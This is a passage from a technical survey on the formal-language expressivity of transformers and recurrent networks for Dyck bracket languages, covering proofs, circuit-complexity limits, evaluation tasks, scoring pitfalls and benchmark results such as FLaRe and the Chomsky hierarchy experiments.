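Yang and colleagues implement the same idea in two transformer layers. The first layer computes the depth divided by the position, as in Yao and colleagues' network. A feed-forward network turns every negative value into a positive error of the same size and every other value into 0. In the example, the errors are 1/3 at position 3 and 1/5 at position 5. The second layer averages the errors over the string, which gives (1/3 + 1/5)/6, or about 0.09. The string is correct only if this average and the final depth are both exactly 0.

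Testing for exactly 0 is difficult because, in a string of length n, a nonzero final depth can produce an average as small as 1/n, and the average error can be as small as 1/n². A feed-forward network changes its output gradually, so with any fixed set of weights it gives nearly the same output for 0 and for a small enough number. Yang and colleagues therefore either leave the final comparison to a check outside the network or choose the weights for a maximum string length.

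### Hahn's proofs and how networks escape them

In 2020, Michael Hahn published two proofs that transformers cannot handle unbounded bracket languages. These are the best-known negative results in this field, and each depends on a particular assumption.

One limit applies to transformers with hard attention. Hahn showed that, for any such transformer, some symbols in a long string can be fixed so that the answer depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols, however many there are. Whether the brackets match can depend on all the remaining symbols, so these transformers cannot recognize even Dyck-1, as Yao and colleagues note. Limiting the nesting depth avoids this problem, as in their layer-by-layer network.

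The other proof concerns ordinary soft attention, which takes a weighted average. It assumes that the network's components have a bounded slope, meaning that a small change in their input produces at most a proportionally small change in their output. Suppose a network averages +1 and −1 over a correct string of brackets. Changing the last bracket from closing to opening moves the average from 0 to 0.002 if the string has 1,000 brackets, but only to 0.000002 if it has a million. Because every later step has a bounded slope, the network's outputs for the correct and incorrect strings become more alike as the length grows. The network may still classify both strings correctly, but it can't keep assigning a high probability to both right answers.

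Layer normalisation breaks this assumption. It divides a vector by the vector's own size, so it can enlarge a tiny difference to a fixed one. Yao and colleagues point out that its slope may grow in proportion to n, and their two-layer network uses it to magnify small differences. Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, so Hahn's second proof does not show that they cannot represent Dyck-2. The proof does identify a practical difficulty, because a network that must magnify differences of size 1/n needs more precision as strings get longer.

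### Why one layer is not enough

The two-layer network first computes the depth and then uses it to find a bracket. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that, to do both, a single layer would have to grow almost in proportion to the string's length, even for Dyck-(2,2).

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both know the network's weights. Alice sees the symbols at the odd positions and Bob those at the even positions. A one-layer transformer bases its answer on attention at the last position, and the two can calculate that together with few messages. After sharing the last symbol and the highest score, each adds up the attention weights and the weighted values for their own positions, and they exchange the totals. For a network of width w with H heads and p-bit numbers,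 and a string of length N, they need at most

$$3wH(p + \log_2 N)$$

bits.

Next, the proof shows that no method can recognise Dyck-(2,2) with so few bits unless w or H is large. In a correct string, the depth after an odd position is odd and cannot exceed 2, so it is always 1. Alice's symbols therefore determine Bob's. Suppose Alice sees `(`, `]` and `(` at positions 1, 3 and 5. Position 2 must be `[`, or the `]` would have no partner. Position 4 must be `)`, because the opening bracket at position 5 would otherwise bring the depth above 1. Position 6, the last, must be `)` to close the bracket opened at position 5. The only correct string is `([])()`.

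Alice's first symbol can be either of the two opening brackets, and each later one can be any of the four brackets. That makes

$$2 \cdot 4^{N/2-1} = 2^{N-1}$$

possibilities, each with a different correct answer from Bob. Checking that Bob has the right one takes at least N − 1 bits, and so

$$wH \geq \frac{N-1}{3(p + \log_2 N)}$$

A recurrent network escapes this limit because it reads the string in order. If Alice had the first half and Bob the second, Alice would only need to tell Bob which brackets are still open at the midpoint, and there are at most two. The advantage depends on the task. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that when a model has to return the symbol at a given position, one narrow transformer layer is enough, while a recurrent network's state must grow in proportion to the string's length.

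The bound is weak for strings of ordinary length. With 32-bit numbers and one head, it requires a width of only 4 for 400 symbols and about 690 for 100,000. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect on Dyck-(2,2) up to length 100 but performed poorly on longer strings. Two-layer transformers and LSTMs of width 64 were nearly perfect up to length 400. These results are consistent with the theorem but not explained by it, because a width of 256 is far above what it requires at these lengths. Something else must have made a one-layer solution hard to find in training.

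The proof does not extend to two layers, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that no argument of the same kind can.

### What hard attention and counting can express

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports that transformers with hard attention and masks recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be described by joining simpler descriptions and combining them with "or" and "not", without unlimited repetition. The language of `ab` repeated any number of times is star-free, even though it is usually written with a star, as (ab)\*. It can be described without repetition as the empty string plus all strings that start with a, end with b and never have two equal letters in a row. The language of strings with an even number of a's is not star-free, because a recogniser has to keep track of whether the number so far is even or odd.

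Hard-attention transformers can recognize Dyck-(k,m) for every k and m because it is star-free, but they cannot recognize Dyck-1, which is not even regular. The transformer in this theorem needs no numerical position codes. When several positions tie for the highest score, the head attends to the nearest one, so it can find the nearest unmatched bracket by giving all unmatched brackets the same top score.

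C-RASP covers a different set of languages, which includes Dyck-1, as the program above shows, and the bounded languages. For one bracket type and depth 4, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a program that checks whether the depth stays between 0 and 4. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves that C-RASP can also express Dyck-(k,m) with several types. One way is to count each type of bracket separately at each level. Opening and closing brackets alternate at each level, so a closing bracket of the wrong type immediately makes the closings of that type outnumber the openings. In `([)]`, the third symbol closes a round bracket at level 2, where no round bracket has opened.

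This trick needs a number of counts that grows with the depth limit, but a C-RASP program has only a fixed number. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) proves that C-RASP cannot express Dyck-2 or any Dyck-k with more bracket types. The proof uses strings of n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. In Dyck-2, the first half can take $2^n$ forms, each of which needs a different second half. If the program has s counts, each between 0 and n, then after the first half they have at most $(n+1)^s$ combinations of values, and the rest of the computation depends only on those values and the remaining symbols. With ten counts, two different stacks must produce the same values by depth 60, since $2^{60}$ is larger than $61^{10}$, and the program cannot tell them apart. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses the same calculation to show that C-RASP cannot look up a symbol at an arbitrary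 position.

By contrast, C-RASP can express Shuffle-Dyck with any number of bracket types, although Shuffle-Dyck is not context-free with two or more types. Nesting is difficult for C-RASP because matching brackets relates two particular positions, and C-RASP only allows properties of single positions.

A transformer can do more than C-RASP because its heads don't have to spread their attention evenly. The second layer of Yao and colleagues' transformer and the fourth layer of Hayakawa and Sato's both compare one position with another, which C-RASP cannot do. C-RASP's failure on Dyck-2 therefore doesn't prove that transformers fail. Researchers still use C-RASP to predict which languages a trained transformer will handle on longer strings. A 2026 comparison of seven theories confirmed these predictions for some tasks but not others.

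### Where fixed-depth transformers stop

To find an upper limit on what transformers can do, researchers compare them with Boolean circuits. These are networks of simple gates that turn an input of zeros and ones into a single answer. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the answer, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. Three classes are relevant here, and all of them allow the number of gates to grow polynomially with the length of the input:

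| Class | Gates | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | "and", "or", "not", with any number of inputs | fixed |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that test whether enough inputs are 1 | fixed |
| NC¹ | "and", "or", "not", with at most two inputs | grows with log N |

Each class contains the one above it. TC⁰ circuits can decide whether most of their inputs are 1 and can recognise unbounded Dyck-1, while AC⁰ circuits can do neither. TC⁰ circuits can also recognise Dyck-k for every k, because they can compute the depth at all positions at once by counting, and then match each closing bracket with its partner independently of the others.

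Transformers with a fixed number of layers fall within TC⁰ if their numbers have about log N bits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* adds that if the number of bits stays fixed as N grows, even transformers with soft attention fall within AC⁰. They then cannot recognize bracket languages with unbounded nesting, and neither can a recurrent network with finitely many states.

If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as is widely conjectured, the hardest languages in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰ and no fixed-depth transformer can recognise them. Some of these languages are regular. One example is based on tracking the order of five objects as the input rearranges them, which a finite-state machine can do with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before, and there is no known way to compute the final order in a fixed number of parallel steps. By contrast,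 a five-layer transformer can recognise Dyck-2 even though that language needs a stack, so the kind of memory a language needs is a poor guide to how hard it is for transformers to recognise.

One context-free example is the Boolean formula value problem, which involves deciding whether a formula of true and false values, such as (1 ∨ 0) ∧ 1, is true. Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A formula may be nested to any depth, and each operator depends on the results of the parts inside it. Jerad and colleagues use the problem as a test of transformers with more resources.

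### Parsing with repeated layers and blank symbols

Jerad and colleagues study two such resources, looping and padding. Looping runs the same group of layers several times, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Padding adds blank symbols to the end of the input, and the network can use their vectors to store intermediate results. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes looping as extra sequential depth and padding as extra workspace. With a fixed number of layers, even a polynomial amount of padding doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, so harder languages require looping.

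Jerad and colleagues prove that the following amounts are enough for a string of length N, up to constant factors:

| Context-free languages | Blank symbols | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| All | N⁶ | log N |
| Those with an unambiguous grammar | N³ | (log N)² |
| Those with an unambiguous linear grammar | N² | log N |

A linear grammar has at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each rule, as the grammar for even-length palindromes does. The figures assume that some heads can look in both directions. If every head has a causal mask, each power of N increases by one.

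The method for all context-free languages works by checking whether a given nonterminal A can generate the symbols from position i to position j. The string belongs to the language if the start symbol S can generate all of it. One way to check a span is to apply a rule that splits it in two, then check each part. But for 1,000 nested pairs of brackets, this would remove one pair at a time and take about 1,000 steps.

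To save time, the method also considers strings with a gap. It can check whether S generates 500 opening brackets, then another S, then 500 closing brackets. At the same time, it can check whether that inner S generates the 500 pairs in the middle. Each check is half the size of the original, and the method can divide it again. Any tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, so a balanced division exists for any grammar. The number of steps therefore grows only with log N.

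A string with a gap has four boundaries, so an input of N symbols leads to about N⁴ such questions, and each can be divided in about N² ways. The division that will work isn't known in advance, so the method tries them all at once, which uses N⁶ blank symbols. For an input of 50 symbols, that is about 15.6 billion. Jerad and colleagues call this potentially impractical. They prove that N⁶ blank symbols are enough, but they don't prove that a transformer needs that many.

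An unambiguous grammar makes the search smaller. Starting from single symbols, the network marks each combination of a nonterminal and a stretch of the string once it has confirmed that the nonterminal can produce that stretch. In each round, it draws a link from one combination to another if confirming the second would also confirm the first, given those already confirmed. It then searches for chains of links that end in a confirmed combination. When the grammar is unambiguous, at most one chain connects any two combinations, so the links leading from each one form a tree, which the network can evaluate in about log N steps. About log N rounds are enough, so the network needs about (log N)² repetitions. There are N² combinations and N³ links, so it also needs N³ blank symbols, or 125,000 for a string of 50.

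One round is enough for linear grammars because each rule adds only single letters to a nonterminal, and the network starts by confirming all the single letters.

Boolean formulas need no padding if they are written in postfix notation, where each operator comes after the two values it combines. The formula above becomes `1 0 ∨ 1 ∧`, and every position can find its operands and store its own result. Deeply nested formulas would still take many rounds if each operator were evaluated only after its operands. Jerad and colleagues use a known parallel method that halves the unresolved depth in every round, so log N rounds suffice.

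### Testing the larger transformers

The experiments by Jerad and colleagues that supplied the earlier scores for Dyck-2 and palindromes covered six languages in all. The padded network received a number of blank symbols proportional to N. The figures are the best accuracy in five training runs, in per cent:

| Language | Fixed depth | With looping | With looping and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| n a's followed by n b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
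| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Even-length palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, usual notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, postfix notation | 67 | 75 | 75 |

Looping and padding together improved accuracy by 4 points on Dyck-2 and palindromes and by 8 on postfix formulas. The postfix result agrees best with the theory, which predicts that looping will help there and that padding is unnecessary. Accuracy improved by only 1 point when the same formulas were written in the usual notation.

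Expressivity cannot explain most of the errors. The two-layer counting method can recognise Dyck-1 up to any chosen maximum length, but training did not produce a correct solution, and the best fixed-depth transformer reached only 85 per cent. Dyck-2 also has a correct solution with a fixed number of layers, so the 4 extra points must come from making a good solution easier to learn or from chance differences between runs. Only the best of five runs was reported for each network, so differences of a few points are weak evidence either way.

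## What the network is asked to do and how it is scored

Jerad and colleagues report accuracies for recognition, the task of accepting or rejecting whole strings. Most experiments on bracket languages use other tasks, and a network can pass one task and fail another on the same strings. Some scores are high even for a network that ignores most of the nesting.

### Five tasks on one string

Recognition requires one answer after the last symbol of a string. For `([]{})`, which has three bracket types, the correct answer is "accept". Butoi and colleagues compute a probability from the network's final vector and count one half or more as acceptance.

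In legal-next-symbol prediction, the network names the set of all symbols that could come next. For a language L and a prefix u, that set is

$$\text{Next}(u) = \{a : uav \in L \text{ for some string } v\} \cup \{\text{end} : u \in L\}$$

A symbol a belongs to the set if some correct string begins with u followed by a, and the end token belongs to it if u is a correct string. In ordinary language modelling, the network instead gives every symbol a probability, and training raises the probability of the symbol that actually comes next. Closing-bracket prediction applies only where the next symbol is a closing bracket, and the network must predict its type.

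| Read so far | Legal next symbols | Actual next symbol | Closing bracket to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `(` `[` `{` end | `(` | – |
| `(` | `(` `[` `{` `)` | `[` | – |
| `([` | `(` `[` `{` `]` | `]` | `]` |
| `([]` | `(` `[` `{` `)` | `{` | – |
| `([]{` | `(` `[` `{` `}` | `}` | `}` |
| `([]{}` | `(` `[` `{` `)` | `)` | `)` |
| `([]{})` | `(` `[` `{` end | end | – |

In a string-to-string task, the network reads one string and writes another. In *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models* (2019), Yu, Vu and Kuhn had networks complete a prefix with closing brackets, so the correct output for `([]{` is `})`. Another common task is reversal, which turns `([]{})` into `)}{][(`.

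These tasks give a network different amounts of information during training. Recognition gives it one yes-or-no label per string, while legal-next-symbol prediction gives it the full set of legal next symbols at every position, including those the string doesn't use there. After `(`, for example, the target set includes `{` even if the string continues with `[`.

Scores for language modelling must account for random choices, which no network can predict. With five bracket types, six of the eleven possible symbols are legal at every point. In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, Bernardy (2018) calculates that a perfect predictor would predict the next symbol correctly about 17 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for blind guessing, and therefore scores only the closing brackets.

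Perplexity avoids this problem if the experimenter knows the lowest value that any model could reach. Skachkova, Trost and colleagues (2018), in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived that value for their random strings. Their generator starts with an opening bracket. At each later step it opens another with probability p, and otherwise closes the top bracket or, if none is open, ends the string. For k types, their result is equivalent to a minimum of

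$$\frac{\log_2 k - 2p\log_2 p - 2(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{3-2p}$$

bits per symbol, and the perplexity is 2 raised to that power. With two types and p = 3/8 the minimum perplexity is 2.450, and their LSTM reached 2.481. A model that knew everything except the types of the closing brackets would score about 3.33, so the LSTM had clearly learned most of them. But the average does not show where the remaining errors are. Slightly wrong probabilities everywhere could produce the same gap as complete failure on a few deeply nested brackets.

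### From next symbols to membership

If a network predicts exactly the set of legal next symbols after every valid prefix, meaning every beginning of some correct string, its predictions can be used to decide whether any string belongs to the language. A string belongs exactly when each of its symbols is in the set predicted just before it, and the end token is in the set predicted after the whole string.

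If w is correct, each of its prefixes can continue as w does, so every check succeeds. If w is incorrect, there are two cases:

- Some prefix of w is not the beginning of any correct string. Take the shortest such prefix. Without its last symbol it is valid, so the network's prediction there is right and excludes that last symbol. The check fails.
- Every prefix of w is valid, including w itself. Since w is not in the language, the end token is not in the predicted set, and the final check fails.

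The procedure rejects `([)]` at the third symbol and `([]` at the end. It needs correct predictions only after valid prefixes, which is convenient because experimenters usually train and test such predictors only on valid strings.

The proof fails if the predictor is only nearly perfect. Lan and colleagues describe a network that predicts another b after every b, in a language whose strings are n a's followed by n b's. Scored only on the fully predictable symbols (everything after the first b), it makes one mistake per string, at the end. When n = 1,000, it gets 999 of 1,000 predictions right. Yet it never predicts the end of a nonempty string, so the recogniser built from it rejects every nonempty string in the language.

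Scores per symbol also look much better than scores per string. If a network is right on 99 per cent of symbols and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 symbols of a string right with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In principle, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean anything from one mistake in every string to 99 perfect strings in every hundred. In real networks, errors tend to be concentrated in deeply nested strings.

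Converting whole-string accuracy to per-symbol accuracy helps when comparing experiments. Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs got 75.1 per cent of Dyck-2 strings of 52 to 100 symbols entirely right. If errors were independent, that would correspond to getting about 99.6 per cent of symbols right. The 1.39 per cent that Suzgun and colleagues report for their plain LSTM would still correspond to about 94 per cent of symbols.

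### Brackets that need no memory

Many closing brackets come directly after their partners, as in `()`. A network can get these right by looking at the last symbol alone.

Across all balanced arrangements of n pairs of brackets, an average of (n + 1)/2 closing brackets come directly after their opening partners, because as many arrangements have j such closing brackets as have n + 1 − j. For three pairs, the five arrangements `()()()`, `()(())`, `(())()`, `(()())` and `((()))` contain 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 of them, or 10 of the 15 closing brackets. In long random strings, the share approaches one half.

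With two types, a network that closes the last bracket if it was an opening one, and otherwise guesses, therefore scores about

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%$$

in closing-bracket prediction. With k types it scores about 1/2 + 1/(2k), which is still 52.5 per cent for 20 types. In long strings, about another eighth of the closing brackets have a single complete pair between them and their partners, so a short memory goes a long way too.

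Experimenters have used several methods to keep the common short-distance brackets from dominating the score. Yu and colleagues kept brackets that directly follow their partners in the training data but did not score them. Hewitt and colleagues averaged over distances, which gives the rare long-distance brackets the same weight as the short-distance ones. Sharma and colleagues scored brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

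### The 2018–2019 dispute over LSTMs

In 2018, three experiments with LSTMs on bracket strings reached conflicting conclusions. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, concluded that LSTMs do not learn the rules of nesting. Skachkova and colleagues found LSTMs almost perfect, and Bernardy reported mixed results. All three had the networks predict closing brackets, but the tests had little else in common:

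| Experiment | Strings | What the network had to predict | LSTM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sennhauser and Berwick | 2 types, 100 symbols | a closing bracket, including at distances or depths left out of training | 0.38% error with nothing left out; on average 5 to 6 times more errors on cases left out |
| Skachkova and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 types, about 3 or 8 symbols on average | the last bracket of a complete string | 99.96% to 100% right |
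| Bernardy | 5 types, at most 10 symbols in training | every closing bracket in longer or deeper strings | at least 88% right on longer strings; well above chance but far from perfect on deeper ones |

Sennhauser and Berwick used a million strings, half for training and half for testing. The error rate fell as the LSTM grew, to about 1 per cent at 20 units and 0.38 per cent at 50. They then trained networks only on brackets at certain distances from their partners (2, 6, 10, 14 and so on) and tested them on the distances in between as well. At 10 units, which gave the best generalisation, the error rate was on average 5.4 times higher on the missing distances than on the trained ones. When they instead left out every other level of nesting inside the pair, the error rate was 5.9 times higher on the missing levels. For larger networks, these ratios were 8 to 14. Networks trained only on the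 shorter distances or shallower levels did much worse on longer or deeper ones.

Sennhauser and Berwick argued from this that the LSTM had found a statistical approximation, since a network with the right rules would treat all distances alike. This is a strict standard, because a fivefold increase in the error rate could be a rise from 1 to 5 per cent, which would still leave 95 per cent of the brackets right.

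Skachkova and colleagues' last-bracket task is much easier, because a network can solve it without a stack. Yu and colleagues point out that the missing bracket always belongs to the outermost pair, so a network can count the depth and remember only the type of the latest bracket opened at depth 0. For `()[{}`, it remembers `(`, replaces it with `[`, and answers `]` without storing the type of the bracket inside. This works at any depth. The LSTM's near-minimal perplexity is better evidence of its ability because it depends on every bracket, though the strings were short.

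Bernardy's strings were also short. Each training string had ten brackets, so it could nest at most 5 deep. The training sample contained 102,400 strings out of only 131,250 possible ones, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks could memorise them. One test joined two balanced strings of eight brackets, sometimes inside a further pair. The other put five extra opening brackets before a string and the matching closing brackets after it, allowing depths of up to 10. Bernardy also kept the version of each network that did best on the test data, which makes the results somewhat too favourable.

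Yu and colleagues attributed the conflict to these settings and ran a new experiment, with a million prefixes of up to 100 symbols and two bracket types. If any bracket was open, the network had to name the next legal closing bracket. Otherwise it had to answer with a special end symbol. They compared four networks, all with the same kind of LSTM to read the prefix. When test strings were as deep as the training strings, the networks scored as follows:

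| Network | First answer right | Whole completion right |
|---|---|---|
| Names one bracket, trained on the last position only | 96.4% | – |
| Names one bracket, trained on every position | 98.7% | – |
| Writes the whole completion | 96.3% | 82.1% |
| Writes the whole completion, with attention to the prefix | 99.9% | 97.8% |

They then limited training to the shallowest third of the depth range and tested at up to three times that depth. This split was stricter than Sennhauser and Berwick's because the depth limit applied to the whole string. In the earlier experiment, a training string could still nest deeply outside the pair the network had to complete.

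The network with attention still predicted the first closing bracket reliably at depths beyond the training limit, but its completions failed soon after that limit. In one example, a network trained to depth 10 had to close 20 brackets. It wrote the first nine correctly, then its attention jumped to the beginning of the prefix and it stopped. Scoring only the first bracket would have missed this failure, because predicting that bracket requires only the top of the stack, while a completion requires the whole stack.

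Yu and colleagues based their explanation on comparing the designs of the three earlier experiments. They did not rerun the experiments with one setting changed at a time, but their explanation fits all the results. LSTMs predicted closing brackets well at the depths and distances seen in training and became less reliable beyond them, and each experiment's conclusion depended largely on how far its test went beyond that range.

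### How wrong the incorrect strings are

Recognition tests the whole string, but the result depends on which incorrect strings the experimenter supplies. Four incorrect relatives of `([]{})` show how much this matters:

| Incorrect string | How to make it | What is enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| `]{)([}` | choose six brackets at random | the first symbol |
| `([]{}` | delete the last bracket | the odd length |
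| `([]{}]` | change the type of the last bracket | one count per bracket type |
| `([]{)}` | swap the last two brackets | the stack top |

If half the test strings are correct and half are random brackets of random length, a network could reach about 94 per cent accuracy without tracking depth. It could reject every string that has odd length, starts with a closing bracket or ends with an opening one. This rule accepts all the correct strings and rejects about seven eighths of the random ones.

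*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* measures the effect with three grades of incorrect string. The easiest are random. The next grade consists of correct strings with edits to up to a quarter of their length. The hardest are near-misses that keep the overall pattern, such as n − 1 a's, n + 1 b's and n c's for the language with equal numbers of all three. On that language, LSTMs trained on up to 40 symbols and tested on 41 to 500 gave these accuracies over ten runs:

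| Incorrect strings | Trained LSTM, average | Trained LSTM, best run | LSTM with untrained recurrent weights, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| Edited | 90.2% | 98.1% | 78.6% |
| Near-misses | 74.4% | 87.5% | 74.5% |

The last column shows a network in which only the final yes-or-no layer was trained and the recurrent weights kept their random starting values. It still scored 93 per cent when the negative examples were random strings. When they were near-misses, training the rest of the LSTM did not raise the average score.

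For Dyck languages, the same work reports results with edited strings only. The trained LSTMs averaged 83 per cent on Dyck-1 and 87 per cent on Dyck-2 and Dyck-6, while those with untrained recurrent weights averaged 69 to 72 per cent. The trained LSTMs scored lowest on Dyck-1, although it is not the hardest of these languages; its network had only 2 units, compared with 12 for Dyck-6.

Butoi and colleagues built a benchmark of 18 languages called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition). Half of the strings they propose as incorrect are random, and half are made by editing correct strings. They trained networks of about 64,000 weights on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500.

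They used two validation sets to separate two questions. With validation strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing guides the network towards the right behaviour on longer strings, so the result reflects the pattern that the architecture favours. With validation strings of up to 80 symbols, the experimenters can pick out a run that extends correctly, which gives a better idea of what the architecture can learn at all. The results for Dyck-(2,3) were:

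| Network | Short validation, average of ten runs | Long validation, best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 70% | 82% |
| Simple RNN | 95% | 100% |
| LSTM | 91% | 98% |

The transformer's scores are weaker than they look, because a network that accepted every correct or edited string and rejected only the random ones would score about 75 per cent. Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer had most trouble with incorrect strings one or two edits away from a correct one. The construction by Yao and colleagues shows that transformers can recognise this language in principle, so the problem lies in what these networks learned.

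Edited strings still leave a shortcut, because a single insertion or deletion makes the length odd. To test whether the network tracks the top of the stack, an experimenter would need more strings like `([]{)}`, in which the depth and bracket counts are right and only the order is wrong.

Butoi and colleagues also tested whether a single yes or no per string gives a network too little information to learn from. They added legal-next-symbol prediction, language modelling or both to the training. This helped in some cases, such as the simple RNN when comparing a string's first and last symbols, and hurt in others. Across all languages and architectures, training on recognition alone most often worked best.

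### String-to-string tasks and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Context-sensitive languages rank above the regular and context-free languages, and recognising them takes a machine that can read and change any entry on a tape as long as the input. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to see where each architecture fits in the hierarchy.

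"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" uses string-to-string tasks instead of recognition, because there is no general way to construct a finite set of incorrect strings that is sure to be sufficient. The network reads the input, followed by a blank symbol for each symbol of the answer, and fills in the blanks. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs had 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of ten runs and the best settings. A score of 90 or more counts as a pass. The Stack-RNN below uses Joulin and Mikolov's stack, and the Tape-RNN has a memory in which it can move left and right.

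| Task | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | | | | | |
| Compare first and last symbols | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 |
| Odd or even number of one symbol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Follow moves around a five-point cycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
| **Deterministic context-free** | | | | | |
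| Carry out pushes and pops | 56.0 | 100 | 100 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 |
| Solve an equation | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| **Context-sensitive** | | | | | |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Find the missing symbol in a doubled string | 52.3 | 55.2 | 100 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
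| Put odd positions before even ones | 51.0 | 51.9 | 100 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Take a binary square root | 54.3 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| Sort numbers from a small range | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on most tasks and 20 per cent on the cycle task, the sorting task and the two arithmetic tasks. The simple RNN passed all the regular tasks and nothing else. Adding a stack let it pass most of the deterministic context-free tasks, and adding a tape let it pass most of the context-sensitive ones. The transformer and the LSTM did not fit the hierarchy. The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks, yet both models passed sorting, which is context-sensitive but only requires counting how often each number occurs.

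The 90 per cent threshold is lenient for long outputs. If errors were independent, a network that got 90 per cent of symbols right would almost never produce a fully correct string of 100 symbols. This matters only for the transformer's and the LSTM's sorting scores, because every other passing score is either perfect or from a task with a one-symbol answer.

Butoi and colleagues object that these experiments do not test the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies languages by their recognisers. Functions from strings to strings would have a separate hierarchy, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they rank string-to-string tasks and not languages. In the reversal task, for example, the possible inputs and the possible outputs each form a regular language, since any string of a's and b's is allowed, but producing the output takes a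 stack. The blanks also tell the network where the input ends, so the task resembles recognising palindromes with a marked centre, which requires no guessing about where the middle is.

FLaRe includes recognition versions of these tasks, and some results changed. On the cycle task, the simple RNN and the LSTM reached at most 93 per cent, down from 100, because they failed to reject strings with the right format but the wrong final position. On the task of comparing first and last symbols, the transformer averaged 99 per cent, the LSTM 83 and the simple RNN 60, although all three reached 100 in their best runs with longer validation strings. For reversal, the simple RNN's best score was 95 per cent in recognition but 62 in writing the answer. It may reject many incorrect strings without comparing their two halves, so the higher score does not show that it can reverse a string.

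The objection therefore affects the ranking of individual tasks and architectures more than the general result for ordinary networks. When the task was recognition, no RNN, LSTM or transformer achieved a perfect score on any language that requires a stack. The only nonregular language that any of them mastered was the one in which 1s outnumber 0s, which requires only a counter. FLaRe did not include networks with an attached stack or tape, so it does not test the other half of Delétang and colleagues' result. It also does not settle how those networks would do on brackets, because none of the 15 tasks is a Dyck language, although arithmetic with brackets comes closest.

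### Scoring against the amount of training data

Two networks may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data, so Lan and colleagues combine accuracy and training size in one score, B. In their experiments, B is the largest number b for which a network trained on 1,000/b strings gets 1,000 × b new strings right. A network that scores 4, for example, trained on 250 strings and got 4,000 new ones right. The test strings are the ones that follow the longest training string in order of length.

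They compared a plain LSTM with two networks with attached memory and a network trained by minimum description length. The last method looks for the network that minimises the number of bits needed to describe both the network and the data. Ordinary training cannot do this, so an evolutionary search varies the networks and keeps the better ones. The scores for three of the languages were:

| Network | n a's, n b's, 0.5% errors allowed | n a's, n b's, no errors allowed | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
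|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| LSTM with a stack | 10 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| RNN with a tape-like memory | 10 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Minimum description length | 10 | 10 | 2 | below 1 |

All four networks seem to have learned the language of n a's followed by n b's from 100 examples when the scoring allows a small error margin. The margin hides failures to predict the end of the string, so only the last network keeps its score when the margin is removed.

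No network scored above zero on Dyck-2, but the largest training set had only 1,000 strings. Suzgun and colleagues trained their best stack network on 5,000 strings, and it got nearly every Dyck-2 string right in a test on strings longer than those in training. Lan and colleagues suspect that the minimum-description-length network failed because of the search used to find it, which is known to miss better networks that people can build by hand.

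The score also measures different things for different languages. The language of a's and b's has one string for each n, so a test of 10,000 new strings runs from n = 20 to beyond n = 10,000. Dyck-1 has 58,786 strings with exactly eleven pairs. If the longest training string had ten pairs, a test of 10,000 strings would never go beyond eleven pairs.

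## How training strings and model settings change the verdict

Two experiments that train the same kind of network on the same bracket language can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it learned the language. Sometimes this happens because one experiment's random generator produces mostly short strings with shallow nesting, while the other's produces long, deeply nested ones. Details of the network and its training, such as the positional encoding, can also change the result.

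### How deep random strings go

A simple generator for one bracket type follows the Dyck grammar and chooses its rules at random:

```
S → [S]S    with probability 1/3
S → ε       with probability 2/3
```

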